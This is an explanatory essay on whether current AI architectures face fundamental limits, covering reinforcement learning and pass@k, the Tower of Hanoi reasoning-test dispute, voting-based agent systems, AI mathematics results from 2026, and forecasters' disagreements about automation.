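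For tasks related to the pretraining data, pretraining by gradient descent often brings the weights so close to good ones that the method used to search from there matters little. Gan and Isola find that the benefits of more guesses and larger models level off. They suggest that further progress may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good weights could again be too rare to find by chance.

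### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training raises the probability of the successful ones. This method uses gradients, but they can reinforce only what the model has tried. If the model finds a correct solution once in a billion attempts, in practice there will never be one to reinforce during training. Reinforcement learning is therefore a search by trial, and its success depends heavily on the starting model.

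Researchers test how far this search goes with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the result for a test is the average over its problems. Take a test with two problems. The base model, before reinforcement learning, solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 5%. The trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second.

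| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve the second problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. The base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers, and the range of solvable problems often narrowed as training went on. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, all far below what the base models could do with many attempts. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did add new ways of reasoning.

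Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses include it 63% of the time. Pass@k also relies on something outside the model to pick out the correct attempt. And a language model gives almost every text some probability, so a base model may be able to produce a solution, but too rarely for anyone to find it. Raising that solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two would in practice give the model a new ability.

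Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some tasks where the base model was already strong, training still narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

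*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum as another way to go beyond what the base model can do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.1. It solves the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, so training on full problems gets almost no signal. With a curriculum, the model could practise one-step problems first, then two-step problems, and so on. If it masters each step before the next is added, it needs only about ten attempts to see a first success at each stage. The leap results for gradient descent follow the same logic.

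Reinforcement learning does not inherently limit a model to what it could do at the start. AlphaZero began with random weights and learned by playing against itself, which gave it a natural curriculum because its opponent improved along with it.

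## What do these limits say about how far current architectures can go?

These limits are useful for forecasting only if they apply to the whole system people will use, take effect at realistic input sizes, and concern a task that matters. Most of them don't meet all three conditions.

| Limit | Whole system? | Realistic sizes? | A task that matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of a transformer solves only problems in TC0 | No, a chain of thought escapes it | Unknown, because the theorem gives no length | Yes, keeping track of a long series of changes |
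| 100 billion 16-bit weights hold at most 1.6 trillion bits | No, the system can look things up in files | Yes | Only for answers from memory |
| A model can only guess a birthday that its data don't reveal | No, if it can search or ask | Yes | Sometimes |
| No known learner can predict the AES cipher from examples | Yes | Yes | For code-breaking, but for little else |

Only the AES limit passes all three. Extra machines hardly affect it, since a million of the fast computers imagined earlier would still need ten million years to try every key. But the limit is a conjecture, because there might be a faster algorithm that nobody has found. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) expects that some of the algorithms AI discovers will break cryptosystems now in use, though he doesn't say which.

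### A ceiling at eight disks

Most claims that AI has hit a ceiling come from failed tests, not theorems. A much-discussed one came from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple. It tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

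The models had 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at about eight disks, which require 255 moves. Near that point the models also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

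Part of this was a mistake in the test. Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, asks for a way to get pairs of people across a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) points out that six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models as failing on puzzles that have no solution.

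Lawsen also blamed the failures on the length of the answers. But at ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks, and the models failed at well below twelve. Lawsen attributes this to the models cutting long answers short unnecessarily. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. This is weak evidence, because there were few trials and the program is a standard textbook exercise. A model could remember the program and still be unable to carry out the moves.

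Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

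So the ceiling in River Crossing was largely an artefact, but those models did reach a real one in the Tower of Hanoi, and its cause was unresolved. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models did worse on River Crossing because the web contains few large examples of it, which would be a limit of the data.

### How a larger system moves the limit

Five months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reported a system of language models that solved the puzzle with twenty disks, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. The system gave each move to a separate agent and collected answers, discarding any that looked unreliable, until one led the others by a set number of votes.

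A calculation shows why voting is effective. Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.99, errors are independent, and, in the worst case, all wrong answers agree. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 99^k).

| Lead required | Average number of answers per move | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
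| 2 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99% |

With one answer per move, the system would have about a one in 23,000 chance of completing a thousand moves. With four times as much computation, it would very likely complete a million. A limit that comes from an error rate, like the deterministic horizon discussed earlier, can therefore be informative about one model working alone without telling us much about a system built from that model.

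Voting cannot correct a mistake that a model makes in most of its attempts. Someone also has to know how to divide the task, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi and hard for most work. Using more agents is not enough by itself. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini solve the puzzle in conversation, the pair struggled from four disks onwards and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

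External storage and tools relax other limits, much as a chain of thought relaxes the TC0 bound. Files outside the model can hold more text than it can read at once, a search engine can supply facts missing from the training data, and a calculator or solver can do steps that the model didn't learn in training. The whole system is still an algorithm, so it can't solve problems that no algorithm can solve.

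### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

Mathematics has the clearest record of models exceeding their earlier limits. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved hardly any high-school competition problems in 2024. They reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours.

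The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, and so about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic had asked a research version of Claude to attempt it, and Claude failed but improved a related bound. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Golden (2026) reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*.

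The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checkers the next day. Three days after Alpöge's announcement, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows that circuits of additions and multiplications need a size of at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c, to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but they are far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method needs.

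Like hand-coded weights, a success of this kind proves that good enough weights exist, at least in combination with the text, tools and people around the model. It also proves that training found them. None of the four limits can have put the Riemann hypothesis out of reach of such a system. But the proof doesn't show whether a model could do the same in a single pass or how often it would succeed on other problems. It is also limited evidence about transformers, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the designs of their best models.

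Failures are much harder to interpret. Computational Complexity noted that the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release were under 10% of those its model had been given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the model was given about 4,000 problems and that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. Nobody has sorted the roughly 3,600 failures by cause, and they could reflect too little computation, a gap in the model's training, or problems that are hard for everyone.

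Some gaps between the best known method and the proven limit closed quickly. In October, OpenAI's model proved that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps. On November 24, a second OpenAI proof showed that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Aaronson had not expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an architecture cannot do a task at all, and thinks that even if it can, this year's models have an 80% chance of failing. If they do fail, the 30% should rise only to

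0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 35%

whereas a single success brings it down to zero. Claude's failure in August was therefore weak evidence about what Claude would do in November. The record of fallen ceilings needs care too, since people remember the ones that fell. Small transformers trained on final answers alone still fail at parity.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is already good at. Companies care more about whether a change works than why, and they can measure whether it works, for instance by the loss on new text. A persistent search through known ideas could therefore achieve a lot. Patel cites the evaluation organisation METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined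 tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

In the terms used here, Patel treats today's failures mainly as optimiser limits that better training methods will remove. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in defining a good measure, and Patel answers that the loss on new text and the speed of learning an unfamiliar video game are already good measures. These are probably good measures for finding better learning methods, but it is less clear that progress on them will carry over to every kind of expert work.

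Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about what happens if AI improves its own software while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that this feedback leads to extreme superintelligence within three years, because the feedback would have to continue through many factors of ten. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects AI to stop needing huge amounts of data once it has automated research.

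Here the limits are data and the efficiency of training. The measured gains described earlier, such as a factor of 1.4 from better optimisers and about five from better use of scarce text, are small next to many factors of ten. But people found those gains in a few years, and we can't tell from them how many more there are. Erdil doesn't argue for a ceiling on current architectures either. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any game on the video game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

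Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with a simple test of success and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. It also reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

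The likely cause is the training signal. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, but no program can score the choice of a research direction, whose value may take years to emerge. Experts could judge it instead, but they are slow and expensive. This is a shortage of data about what counts as good work, and nothing suggests that suitable weights don't exist. The mathematics results neither confirm nor refute this explanation, because Lean provides the automatic test that open-ended work lacks. Leech and colleagues find that only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, so AI's strength in mathematics is broader than Patel suggests when he names counterexamples as the typical case. Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields.

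Kapoor and colleagues also argue that AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. That may well be right, but theorems about networks have no bearing on how fast people put AI to use.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found the company AMI, calls large language models a dead end. He wants to build "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. His argument rests on a data limit, and *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("Yann LeCun: training AI on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence"; 杨, 2026) gives the figures. Nearly all public text comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or up to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at about 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, has received about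 115 terabytes of visual data.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can take from data. Most of the 115 terabytes is repetition, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. Text still plausibly leaves out much of what a child learns by looking and touching. That would be a reason to train on other data, and transformers can take images and video as input. To justify a different architecture, one would also have to show that predicting tokens is a bad way to learn from such data. Proofs don't settle this, because mathematics requires no observations.

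Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed hold that a system must keep learning after its developers release it. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis" as the claim that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. This combines a capacity limit with a data limit, because no set of weights can hold everything and the training data cannot contain what happens later.

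Continued training is difficult because new material tends to overwrite what a network learned before. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units to random weights. If so, a better training method would let the same architecture keep learning. Patel agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but expects automated AI research to supply those abilities. Developers can also let a model keep notes in files and read them back. Notes are enough for remembering a client's preferences, but it is much less clear that they can replace changes to the weights when the model has to learn a new skill, as a video editor does over months on the job.
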